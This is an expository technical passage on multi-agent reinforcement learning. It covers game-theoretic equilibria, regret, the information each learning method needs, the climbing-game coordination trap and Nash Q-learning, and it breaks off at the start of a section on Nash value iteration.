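# Independent and centralised learning of equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what agents must know and what must be computed

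## What are several learning agents trying to reach?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents learn to act in a shared environment by trying actions and seeing what rewards they get. An agent may be a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a program that plays poker. Researchers have built such systems for Go, Stratego and Diplomacy, and *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) lists finance, transport, cybersecurity and economic policy among the other uses. A single agent can look for the best way to behave, but when several agents are learning, what is best for one depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore usually borrow a goal from game theory and look for an equilibrium, a joint way of playing in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

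### From one agent to many

In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and its goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the sum of rewards over time. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to divide its effort between trying unfamiliar actions and repeating those that have earned high rewards so far. If the process never ends, the sum can be infinite, so a reward $t$ steps ahead is usually multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues for another step. For example, a Mars rover whose battery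 fails with probability 0.05 after every move has $\gamma = 0.95$. The standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Lloyd Shapley described the version with several agents in 1953. A Markov game, or stochastic game, with $m$ players consists of

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a finite set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$;
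- a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a)$ for each agent;
- a distribution from which the environment draws the first state;
- either a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode of play, or a discount factor $\gamma$.

All agents see the state (a later section drops this assumption), act simultaneously, receive their own rewards and move to the next state together. For example, if robots gather items on a grid, the state consists of the positions of the robots and the remaining items. A designer could give every robot a reward of 1 whenever any robot picks something up, which makes the game fully cooperative, or reward only the robots that picked it up, which gives each robot its own interests. If there are two agents and one's gain is always the other's loss, the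 game is zero-sum. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards. With one agent the model is a Markov decision process, and with one state and one step it is a one-shot game, which can be written as a table of payoffs.

A finite-horizon game can approximate a discounted one. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, cut a discounted game off after $\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which changes values by at most about $\epsilon$ when they are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 92 steps.

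### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in what they may depend on. A Markov policy depends on the current state and perhaps on the time step. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it gives the same action probabilities every time the agent returns to that state. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen. Suppose two cars keep meeting at the same narrow bridge. Under a stationary policy, a car might yield with probability 0.3 at every meeting. Under a Markov policy that depends on the time step, it could yield on even-numbered steps, and under a history-dependent policy, it could yield because the other car did so last time.

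Policies also differ in where their randomness comes from. In a product policy each agent randomises independently, while in a correlated policy the agents' choices may depend on a signal that all of them can see. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, represent the randomness as a single random sample that every agent's policy takes as input. A product policy is the special case in which each agent uses its own independent part of the sample.

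The timing of the shared signal also matters, because in some games the existence of a fast algorithm depends on it. A Markov correlated policy has to draw a fresh signal at each step. If a group instead draws one seed before play starts and uses it to choose among fifty stationary product policies, its play as a whole is not a stationary Markov correlated policy. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is because the initial seed can link what the agents do in different states and on different visits to the same state.

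### Value, best response and three equilibria

Write $\pi$ for the joint policy of all agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The value of $\pi$ to agent $i$ is its expected total reward,

$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_i(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

with discounted rewards in the endless case. A best response is a policy $\pi_i'$ that makes $V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}}$ as large as possible, where the multiplication sign means that agent $i$ now acts on its own while the others carry on as before.

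When the other agents keep to fixed Markov policies, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and some deterministic Markov policy is a best response. This guarantee no longer holds if the others draw one of several policies at the start of each episode. Agent $i$ may then infer from the early moves which policy they drew, so a policy with memory can do better. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) therefore compares each agent's policy with history-dependent alternatives, a stricter standard than comparing it only with Markov ones.

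A **Nash equilibrium** is a product policy $\pi$ in which everybody already plays a best response:

$$V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}} \le V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium. Discounted Markov games also have one in stationary Markov policies. The usual goal of a learning algorithm is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

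The inequality guarantees that an equilibrium is stable, but not that its payoffs are good. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. An approximate equilibrium can also be far from any exact one. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, agent 1 chooses A or B and agent 2 chooses C or D. Both agents receive 100 at (A, C), 1 at (B, D) and 0 at (A, D), while (B, C) gives 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C). But (B, D) is a 1-approximate equilibrium, because neither agent can gain more than 1 by switching alone, and this would still be true if (A, C) gave both agents a million.

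A **correlated equilibrium**, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows a shared signal. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action at random and privately tells each agent its own part. The agent can then apply a rewriting rule $\phi_i$, such as "whenever the mediator recommends left, go right". The policy is a correlated equilibrium if no such rule pays:

$$V_i^{(\phi_i \diamond \pi_i) \odot \pi_{-i}} \le V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every rule } \phi_i.$$

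Here $\phi_i \diamond \pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy after rewriting, and the symbol $\odot$ indicates that agent $i$ still receives the common signal.

A **coarse correlated equilibrium** (CCE) also allows the signal but requires fewer kinds of departure to be unprofitable. Each agent must decide before hearing its recommendation whether to follow the scheme or commit to a policy of its own. The inequality is the same as for Nash, $V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}} \le V_i^{\pi}$, except that $\pi$ may be correlated.

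Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. A CCE can be rather weak. In a rock-paper-scissors example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a mediator tells both players "rock", both "paper" or both "scissors", each with probability one third. If they obey, they always draw and earn 0. A player who commits in advance to any one move also earns 0 on average, so the scheme is a CCE. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock too and can win by switching to paper, so the scheme is not a correlated equilibrium. The difference from Nash equilibrium comes entirely from the shared signal, because in a one-shot game a product policy that satisfies the condition for a correlated equilibrium is already a Nash equilibrium.

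### A game of being different

Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match.

If each agent picks its action by tossing its own fair coin, the four joint actions are equally likely. Two of them give a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, because both actions earn 0.5 on average against a fair coin. If both agents instead see one shared coin and play (0,1) on heads and (1,0) on tails, they earn 1 every time. An agent that ignores the coin and commits to 0 or 1 faces an opponent who is equally likely to play either, so it earns 0.5 on average. The shared coin is therefore a CCE, and committing to a fixed action is strictly worse than following it.

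No product policy can reproduce it. Suppose the agents play 1 with independent probabilities $p$ and $q$. To avoid ever matching, they need $pq = 0$ and $(1-p)(1-q) = 0$, so one agent must always play 0 and the other must always play 1. They therefore play (0,1) every time or (1,0) every time, and cannot mix the two.

Fixing the roles in advance would also earn 1, and both fixed arrangements are Nash equilibria, but someone has to assign the roles. The players in this game don't care which role they get, but in Chicken they do. Two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, they earn 6 each; if only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7; if neither swerves, both earn 0. The drivers' combined earnings in the three Nash equilibria are 9, 9 and about 9.33. Garrido-Merchán computes that a mediator can raise the expected total to 10.5, the highest of any correlated equilibrium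 of the game, by recommending "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes where only one driver swerves with probability 1/4.

### Regret, and why it leads to a CCE

Agents that learn do not start from an equilibrium. They play many episodes and change their policies as they go. Regret measures how well one of them has done along the way. If the agents play joint policies $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(T)}$ over $T$ episodes, the regret of agent $i$ is

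$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T} = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}^{(t)}} - V_i^{\pi^{(t)}} \right),$$

which is how much more it would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight. An agent has no regret if this sum, divided by $T$, goes to zero or below. Albrecht and colleagues work through ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player collects −21 where constant defection would have collected −15, a regret of 6, or 0.6 per round. The comparison holds the other player's moves fixed. It therefore leaves out how that player might have reacted to constant defection, which limits what regret can reveal about agents that adapt to each other.

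If every agent has small regret, their average play is an approximate CCE. Suppose every agent's regret is at most $\epsilon T$. The agents jointly pick one episode number $t$ uniformly at random, and each replays its policy from that episode. Call this joint policy $\bar\pi$. Its value to agent $i$ is the average of $V_i^{\pi^{(t)}}$ over the $T$ episodes. If agent $i$ instead commits to some $\pi_i'$ while the others replay episode $t$, it gets the average of $V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}^{(t)}}$. The largest gap between these two averages, over all choices of $\pi_i'$, is exactly $\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T}/T$, which is at most $\epsilon$, so $\bar\pi$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues note that the converse also holds, so if the average of the play is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, then no agent's regret exceeds $\epsilon T$.

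In the game of being different, suppose the agents happen to alternate between (0,1) and (1,0). Each earns 1 per round, while the best constant action would have earned 0.5, so regret is negative. The average of their play is the same distribution that a shared coin flip would produce, and it is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). If they instead alternate between (0,0) and (1,1), each earns nothing, while a constant action would have earned 0.5. Regret then grows by 0.5 per round, and the average of their play is not a CCE.

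The proof requires the agents to pick the episode number together. If each agent picks its own in private, the actions in the run of perfect alternation become two independent fair coin flips, and the reward falls from 1 to 0.5. It is the record of joint play that converges, and the agents need a common random number to act on that record afterwards.

This approach works well for one-shot games. Simple methods such as Hedge, which shifts probability towards the actions that have done best so far, keep regret over $T$ rounds from growing faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the opponents do. Playing four times as many rounds therefore halves the bound on average regret. Agents that meet the stricter standard of no regret against rewriting rules reach the set of correlated equilibria. Markov games are harder because an agent's alternative policy would have led it through different states.

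### Three costs, and what an oracle hides

Methods for reaching an equilibrium can be cheap in one respect and ruinous in another, so it helps to keep three costs apart.

One requirement is information that the agents must observe about one another or share. It may be rewards, policies, value estimates or random bits, and agents may need it during learning, during later play or both. A coin flip that everyone can see requires no computation, but two robots without a radio link cannot share one. Independent learning needs the least information, since each agent updates using only its own observations, actions and rewards.

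Another is samples, the number of episodes the agents must play before they know enough. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which Jin and colleagues call the curse of multiagents. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, so a method that has to try all of them in every state is infeasible.

The last is computation, the work of turning what the agents know into policies. It can be prohibitive even when the agents need no further samples or communication. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even for a single computer that has the game's complete rules, and nobody knows how to solve PPAD-hard problems in polynomial time. A method can therefore need a manageable number of samples and still be computationally inefficient. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier centralised method of this kind, which learns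 a Nash equilibrium from a number of episodes proportional to $H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i / \epsilon^2$ (where $S$ and $A_i$ are the numbers of states and actions). That number is manageable for two or three agents.

Theorists often deal with a hard computation by assuming an oracle, a subroutine whose answer the algorithm takes as correct and whose running time is not counted. A typical theorem then bounds the number of calls or episodes, but not the work inside each call. A bound on the number of calls limits the total running time only if the time per call can also be bounded. An oracle that finds a CCE of a one-shot game from its full payoff table meets this condition, because linear programming can do it in time polynomial in the size of the table. But a call to an oracle that returns a Nash equilibrium of any one-shot game may be as hard as the original problem.

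## What does each approach require the agents to know and share?

Of the three costs, information is the easiest to check, because one can list everything that enters an algorithm's update. Most of the algorithms below adapt Q-learning, a single-agent method that keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The number estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it works out a fresh estimate $y$ and moves the old one towards it:

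$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the gap $y - Q(s,a)$ is called the error. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores by trying another. With several agents, a designer has to decide whose actions, rewards and estimates go into this formula.

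### From one controller to separate learners

The table runs from the most sharing to the least. Central training takes up two rows because it has two common forms.

| Information model | Example | What enters the update | What an agent needs in order to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller chooses joint actions | Central Q-learning | State, joint action, common reward, next state, highest value of any joint action there | The controller's instruction, or a copy of its table and sight of the state |
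| Central training, separate execution | Actor-critic with a central critic | Critic: state, joint action, reward, next state and next joint action. Each agent's policy: the critic's score and the agent's own action | Its own policy |
| Central training, separate execution | Value decomposition networks | State, joint action, common reward, next state, sum of all agents' individual values | Its own values |
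| Separate learners who observe joint actions | Joint-action learner | Joint action, reward, counts of the others' past actions | Its own table and counts |
| Uncoupled learners | Fictitious play | The agent's own payoff function, the others' past actions | Its own payoff function and counts |
| Radically uncoupled (independent) learners | Independent Q-learning | State, own action, own reward, next state | Its own table |

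Central Q-learning treats the team as one agent whose action is the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. A central controller keeps a value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ for every joint action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that agents who all see the state don't need the controller after training. Each can look up the best joint action in its own copy of the table and play its part. The method assumes a common reward. If the agents' rewards differ, there may be no joint action that is best for all of them, so Nash Q-learning computes an equilibrium instead of taking the maximum.

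Central training with separate execution pools information only while the agents learn, typically in a simulator. In an actor-critic method, each agent has a policy with adjustable parameters $\psi_i$ (the actor), and a critic estimates how good the chosen actions are. A central critic $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ takes everyone's actions as input. It learns from the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

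where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the joint action that the agents take next. Each actor then moves by

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\, Q(s,\mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s),$$

which makes agent $i$'s last action more likely if the critic gave the joint action a high score. After training, the agents can discard the critic. When agents have different rewards, a method called MADDPG trains one central critic per agent. COMA, a method for teams with a common reward, tries to isolate each agent's contribution. From the critic's score it subtracts the average score that agent $i$'s policy would have earned while the others' actions stayed as they were.

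Value decomposition networks (VDN) take another route. They approximate the joint value by a sum of individual values, $Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i)$, and train all of them on a single error:

$$r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') - \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i).$$

Because the joint value is a sum of individual values, each agent can maximise its own value, and nobody has to search through the joint actions. QMIX, a successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when an individual value rises. In both methods, agents who each pick their own best action also pick the best joint action according to the combined estimate, though that estimate may still be wrong. Amato expects the factorisation to fail where an agent's best choice depends on what the others do at the same moment.

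Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the terms "independent learner" and "joint-action learner". They studied cooperative games with a single state. Their joint-action learner keeps its own table of joint actions, which it can fill because it sees what the others did. It also counts how often each teammate has chosen each action, and treats those frequencies as the teammate's policy. It then values its own action $a_i$ at

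$$\sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \Pr(a_j),$$

the average over what it believes the others will do.

An uncoupled learner may also respond to the other agents' actions, but not to their payoffs. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) defines such a learner as one that knows its own payoff function and sees the history of play. Fictitious play, which plays a best response to the frequencies of the others' past actions, meets this definition. The joint-action learner nearly meets it, but has to estimate its payoffs by trial. Seeing the others' rewards as well, as Nash Q-learning requires, makes little difference in a cooperative game, where all agents receive the same reward, but matters a great deal in a general-sum game.

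What agents see of each other's play also varies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a version in which two players choose strategies simultaneously and then learn what the other chose. They may learn the full probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors, or only the move that was played. A player who sees only the moves needs many rounds to estimate the probabilities.

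Radically uncoupled learners, also called completely uncoupled or payoff-based, see none of this. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) writes such a learner's strategy at time $t$ as a function of its own past actions and payoffs:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, U_i(a(\tau))\}_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\big).$$

The payoff $U_i(a(\tau))$ depends on everyone's actions, but the agent receives only its value. In games with several states, *A Strategic Learning Algorithm for State-based Games* (2018) also gives each agent the sequence of states. Independent Q-learning fits these limits on information because each agent applies the single-agent formula to its own action and reward as if it were alone.

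Even within this model, theorems can assume different amounts of feedback. Yorulmaz and colleagues analyse two versions of their independent algorithm. With partial feedback, an agent sees only the states it visited, its actions and its costs. With full feedback, it learns after each episode the exact expected cost of every action it could have taken in every state, given the others' current policies. An agent could not observe these expected costs directly, so something that knows the game and the others' policies would have to supply them. A guarantee under full feedback therefore applies to agents that are much better informed than "independent" suggests.

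### Shared random bits

Shared randomness has no column in the table because a method can need it at any level of information. Agents that learn separately may still need a common coin, like the one that let two agents always choose different actions in the previous section's game. According to Yorulmaz and colleagues, agents using V-learning must draw a common index into their learning history to play the equilibrium it has found. SPoCMAR, another decentralised method, also needs common random bits during learning. Neither method is therefore radically uncoupled under Yorulmaz and colleagues' strict definition, which rules out any correlating device.

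Some independent learners need only a little coordination. Deep Q-learning stores past experiences in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. Early independent learners did worse with the buffer than without it, because teammates might be learning from experiences collected at different times. Amato describes a fix in which each agent stores only its own observations, actions and rewards, but all agents use the same random seeds to choose which moments to replay. The agents agree on the seeds beforehand and exchange no data during learning.

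Methods labelled "independent" can involve other kinds of coordination. Independent PPO applies a single-agent method, proximal policy optimisation, to each agent separately. But in its standard implementations, the agents share one neural network and train it on everyone's data, which Amato counts as centralised training. Many methods also assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time.

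### The problem that one agent faces

An independent learner uses a single-agent method, so it matters whether its problem really is a single-agent problem. Suppose the other agents keep to fixed Markov policies $\pi_{-i}$. When agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, the others draw their actions from $\pi_{-i}(\cdot \mid s)$. Averaging over those draws gives agent $i$'s expected reward,

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

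and its transition probabilities,

$$\bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The right-hand sides depend only on $s$ and $a_i$, because they sum over the other agents' actions. They define the ordinary Markov decision process from the previous section, in which agent $i$ looks for its best response.

Suppose two robots have to push a crate into the next room. If both push, the crate gets there with probability 0.9; if only one pushes, it stays put. For a robot whose partner pushes half the time, pushing works with probability 0.45. The robot can learn this from its own attempts without knowing that it has a partner, because its success rate already averages over what the partner does. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) makes the same point about a player who sees only its own payoffs and the state. Against a stationary opponent,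 the player can estimate the value of each of its actions directly, without knowing the opponent's strategy.

This works only while $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed. If the partner learns to push 90% of the time, the success probability rises to 0.81, and the robot faces a different decision process with the same states and actions. A robot that weights its experience before and after the change equally will estimate 0.63, which was never the true probability. If both robots are learning, each one changes the other's decision process as it learns.

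In principle, adding the partner's memory to the state could make the problem fixed again, since a learner's estimates determine how it acts. But the robot can't see those estimates, and if the partner uses a large table or neural network, the state would become enormous.

Exploration causes problems even after all the agents' policies have settled. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, the probability that at least one explores at a given step is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the global exploration. For ten agents that each explore 10% of the time, it is about 65%. An agent whose reward suddenly drops can't tell whether a teammate has changed its policy, a teammate is exploring, or the game is random. If it adapts to a drop caused by exploration or chance,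 it may disrupt the others in turn.

The single-agent proof of convergence therefore doesn't hold for independent Q-learning, though the method can still work. Claus and Boutilier had two independent learners play a game that pays 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching pairs in about half of 100 trials. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly as the actors above do, have a stronger guarantee in cooperative games. If all agents learn simultaneously from the same episodes, their separate gradient steps add up to a gradient step for the whole team, and the team converges to a local optimum. That optimum may be poor, as in the climbing game below.

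### The price of pooling

A central controller faces a fixed problem, because it includes every learner, but the problem is large. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, whereas independent learners need only $10 \times 5 = 50$ values per state between them. Trying each joint action once in a single state, at one per second, would take 113 days, and an eleventh agent would multiply that time by five. Matignon and colleagues compare the two for seven agents with six actions each, where independent learners need 42 values per state and a table of joint actions needs $6^7 = 279{,}936$. Joint-action learners store more in total than a central controller, because every agent keeps its own table of joint actions.

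Neural networks can generalise from one joint action to similar ones, so a controller does not have to try them all. But in a multi-agent variant of the climbing game, the joint network tested in *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) could not learn the correct values within the training time because there were too many joint actions.

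With more computing power, a central controller can handle larger joint action spaces. de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025), in *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, compared a central controller with independent learners in simple games with two to seven agents and two to eight actions each, using PPO for both. As the training budget rose from 1 million to 200 million steps, the controller overtook the independent learners and converged to the best outcome. On larger benchmarks, it needed too much memory and too many samples to be practical.

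### The price of independence

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced, shows what the controller gets in return. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is plainly (a, a). But at the start of learning, the agents choose more or less at random. Against a partner who plays each action one third of the time, agent 1's actions are worth

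$$\tfrac{11-30+0}{3} \approx -6.3, \qquad \tfrac{-30+7+6}{3} \approx -5.7, \qquad \tfrac{0+0+5}{3} \approx 1.7.$$

For agent 2 the values are about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents conclude that action c is best and play it more often, which makes action a look even less promising. They drift towards (c, c) and earn 5 rather than 11.

Action a is agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 already plays it often. If agent 2 splits its other choices equally between b and c, it has to play a more than about 61% of the time before a is worth more than c to agent 1. Neither agent has a reason to start playing a before the other does. Matignon and colleagues call (a, a) a shadowed equilibrium, meaning that the penalty when one agent deviates from it is worse than any outcome when one agent deviates from (c, c).

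The outcome (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can switch to b and get 6. Agent 2 then does better by switching to b as well, and both get 7. They are stuck there, since an agent that tries a alone gets −30. Learners that keep exploring can therefore climb from 5 to 7, but to reach 11 both must switch to a at the same time.

The trap is strong in experiments. Independent Q-learners reached (a, a) in 16% of 500 trials by Matignon and colleagues, even with an exploration schedule tuned to help them. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) reports 50 runs of independent actor-critic learners, which settled on (c, c). These learners didn't even reach the payoff of 7, probably because a policy-gradient method explores by sampling from its own policy, so it hardly ever tries b once the probability of b is close to zero.

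### When extra information doesn't help

A central critic does not stop the agents from settling on a suboptimal joint action. Lyu and colleagues trained one on the climbing game, where it could represent all nine payoffs, including the highest, 11 for (a, a). The agents still ended at (c, c), while a central controller always found (a, a).

The explanation lies in what happens to the critic's knowledge on its way to the actors. Under random play, each joint action occurs one time in nine. Agent 1's average update for action a therefore has the weight

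$$\tfrac{1}{9}(11 - 30 + 0) = -\tfrac{19}{9}.$$

An agent with its own critic has learned that $a$ is worth $-19/3$ and plays it one time in three, which gives the same $-19/9$. In general, an individual critic's value is the central critic's value averaged over the others' actions, $Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}[Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \mid s, a_i]$. The actor can choose only its own action, so its update averages over the others' actions anyway. Lyu and colleagues prove that both kinds of critic give the same expected gradient once they are accurate.

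They also prove that a central critic's updates are at least as noisy as an individual critic's. Under random play, the central critic's score for action a jumps between 11, −30 and 0, while an individual critic's score stays at −6.3. This result, too, assumes accurate critics. A central critic may still help in practice because it is often easier to train, since it takes the other agents' actions as input and doesn't have to average over them.

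Factoring the value function can fail in the same way. Suppose VDN trains on random play in the climbing game. The least-squares fit of a sum of individual values to the nine payoffs puts (a, a) at about −9.2 and (c, c) at about 8.8, while the true values are 11 and 5. The two −30s pull down the individual value of a for both agents, and a sum cannot represent that a is good only when both agents choose it. In the multi-agent variant above, most of the factored networks in *Analysing Factorizations* also misranked the coordinated action. *Analysing Factorizations* suggests that this happens because giving that action's components negative values reduces the total error, even though it makes the estimate for that action badly wrong.

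Joint-action learners know that (a, a) has a payoff of 11, but they too average over what they expect their partners to do. Claus and Boutilier found that they did only slightly better than independent learners in the matching game. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) also attributes this to the averaging, which brings a joint-action learner's value for its own action close to an independent learner's estimate. Central Q-learning instead takes the highest entry in the table without averaging first.

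So the controller's advantage in this game comes less from what it knows than from choosing both actions together. In the *AgentMixer* (2024) experiments, methods with separate actors stayed at a local optimum of the climbing game, even when they trained with a central critic. A method in which the second agent sees the first agent's action before choosing reached a payoff of 11. AgentMixer also reached 11. It first learns a correlated joint policy and then derives separate policies from it, so its agents need to link their choices only during training.

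### Optimism instead of information

Independent learners can sometimes escape the trap without extra information if they change how they interpret their rewards. In distributed Q-learning, an agent raises an estimate when an outcome is better than expected and ignores worse outcomes, treating a bad reward as a teammate's mistake. In the climbing game, both agents soon rate a at 11 and b at 7, while agent 1 rates c at 5 and agent 2 rates it at 6, so both choose a. Matignon and colleagues found that the method reached the optimum in all of their trials. In cooperative games without randomness, it provably finds an optimal policy if each agent changes its chosen action only when its estimate improves. This condition stops the agents from mixing actions from two equally good combinations.

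Random payoffs undermine the method because an optimistic agent rates an action by the highest payoff it has received. When Matignon and colleagues made the payoff of (b, b) random with an average of 7, the method's success rate fell from 100% to 7%. Hysteretic Q-learning also learns from payoffs that are lower than expected, but at a lower rate. It succeeded in 82% of trials with that random payoff and in none when all the payoffs were random. The best method in the comparison, recursive FMQ, weighs an action's best reward against its average according to how often the best one recurs. It succeeded in 58% of trials when all the payoffs were random, but it works only in games with a single state.

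Optimism also relies on the common reward, because a teammate who earns the same 11 has an incentive to help reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an optimistic learner would value defection at the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, but a partner who is also learning will soon stop cooperating.

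## Why do methods that compute a Nash equilibrium depend on an intractable oracle?

Nash Q-learning extends central Q-learning to agents with different rewards by replacing the maximum in the update formula with a Nash equilibrium. Every update therefore depends on computing an equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

### One update of Nash Q-learning

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) describes a method that keeps a value for every joint action, as central Q-learning does, but a separate one for each agent. In the two-agent version in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998), each learner maintains a table of its own values and a table of the other agent's. It has to observe the other agent's actions and rewards to fill both tables.

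Suppose the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$, receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and arrive in state $s'$. Each learner then does the following:

1. It looks up the values $Q_1(s',\cdot), \dots, Q_m(s',\cdot)$ and treats them as the payoff tables of a one-shot game, often called the stage game.
2. It solves the stage game for a Nash equilibrium $\sigma$, a product policy over the agents' actions.
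3. It computes what each agent $j$ earns on average at that equilibrium, $\mathrm{Nash}_j(s') = \sum_b \sigma(b)\, Q_j(s',b)$.
4. It updates all $m$ tables:

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r_j + \gamma\, \mathrm{Nash}_j(s') \,\big].$$

With one agent, the equilibrium is just the best action, and the formula becomes ordinary Q-learning.

The stage game may have several equilibria. Suppose the values in $s'$ are the payoffs of Chicken, the two-driver game from the first section. Suppose also that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that agent 1 received a reward of 1 for the transition to $s'$. The three equilibria of Chicken give agent 1 a payoff of 7, 2 or about 4.67, so its update target is 7.3, 2.8 or 5.2, depending on which equilibrium the solver returns. If each agent's solver returns the equilibrium that favours that agent, the two learners store contradictory tables. When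 they next meet in $s'$, both drive straight on and earn 0. The agents therefore need the same solver, or at least the same rule for choosing among equilibria.

Hu and Wellman's convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that either every stage game that arises during learning has an equilibrium that gives all agents their highest possible payoff, or every one has a saddle point. A saddle point is an equilibrium at which each agent benefits if the others deviate. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a saddle point, but no equilibrium of Chicken meets either condition.

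The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two small grid games whose stage games violated them. Learning always converged in the game with a single equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Agents using Nash Q-learning were still more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than agents using single-agent Q-learning, and both agents did better even when only one used Nash Q-learning.

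The method needs every agent's values, which requires seeing every agent's rewards. With ten agents and five actions each, a learner stores one value per agent for each of 9,765,625 joint actions, or about 98 million numbers per state. The method also needs an equilibrium solver at every step. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* therefore suggests viewing such methods as ways to compute an equilibrium rather than as models of how self-interested agents would naturally learn.

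### Nash value iteration

If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, a computer can skip the trial and error. Nash value iteration works backwards from the last step of an episode. It starts with $V_{i,H+1} = 0$ and computes, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$ and every state,

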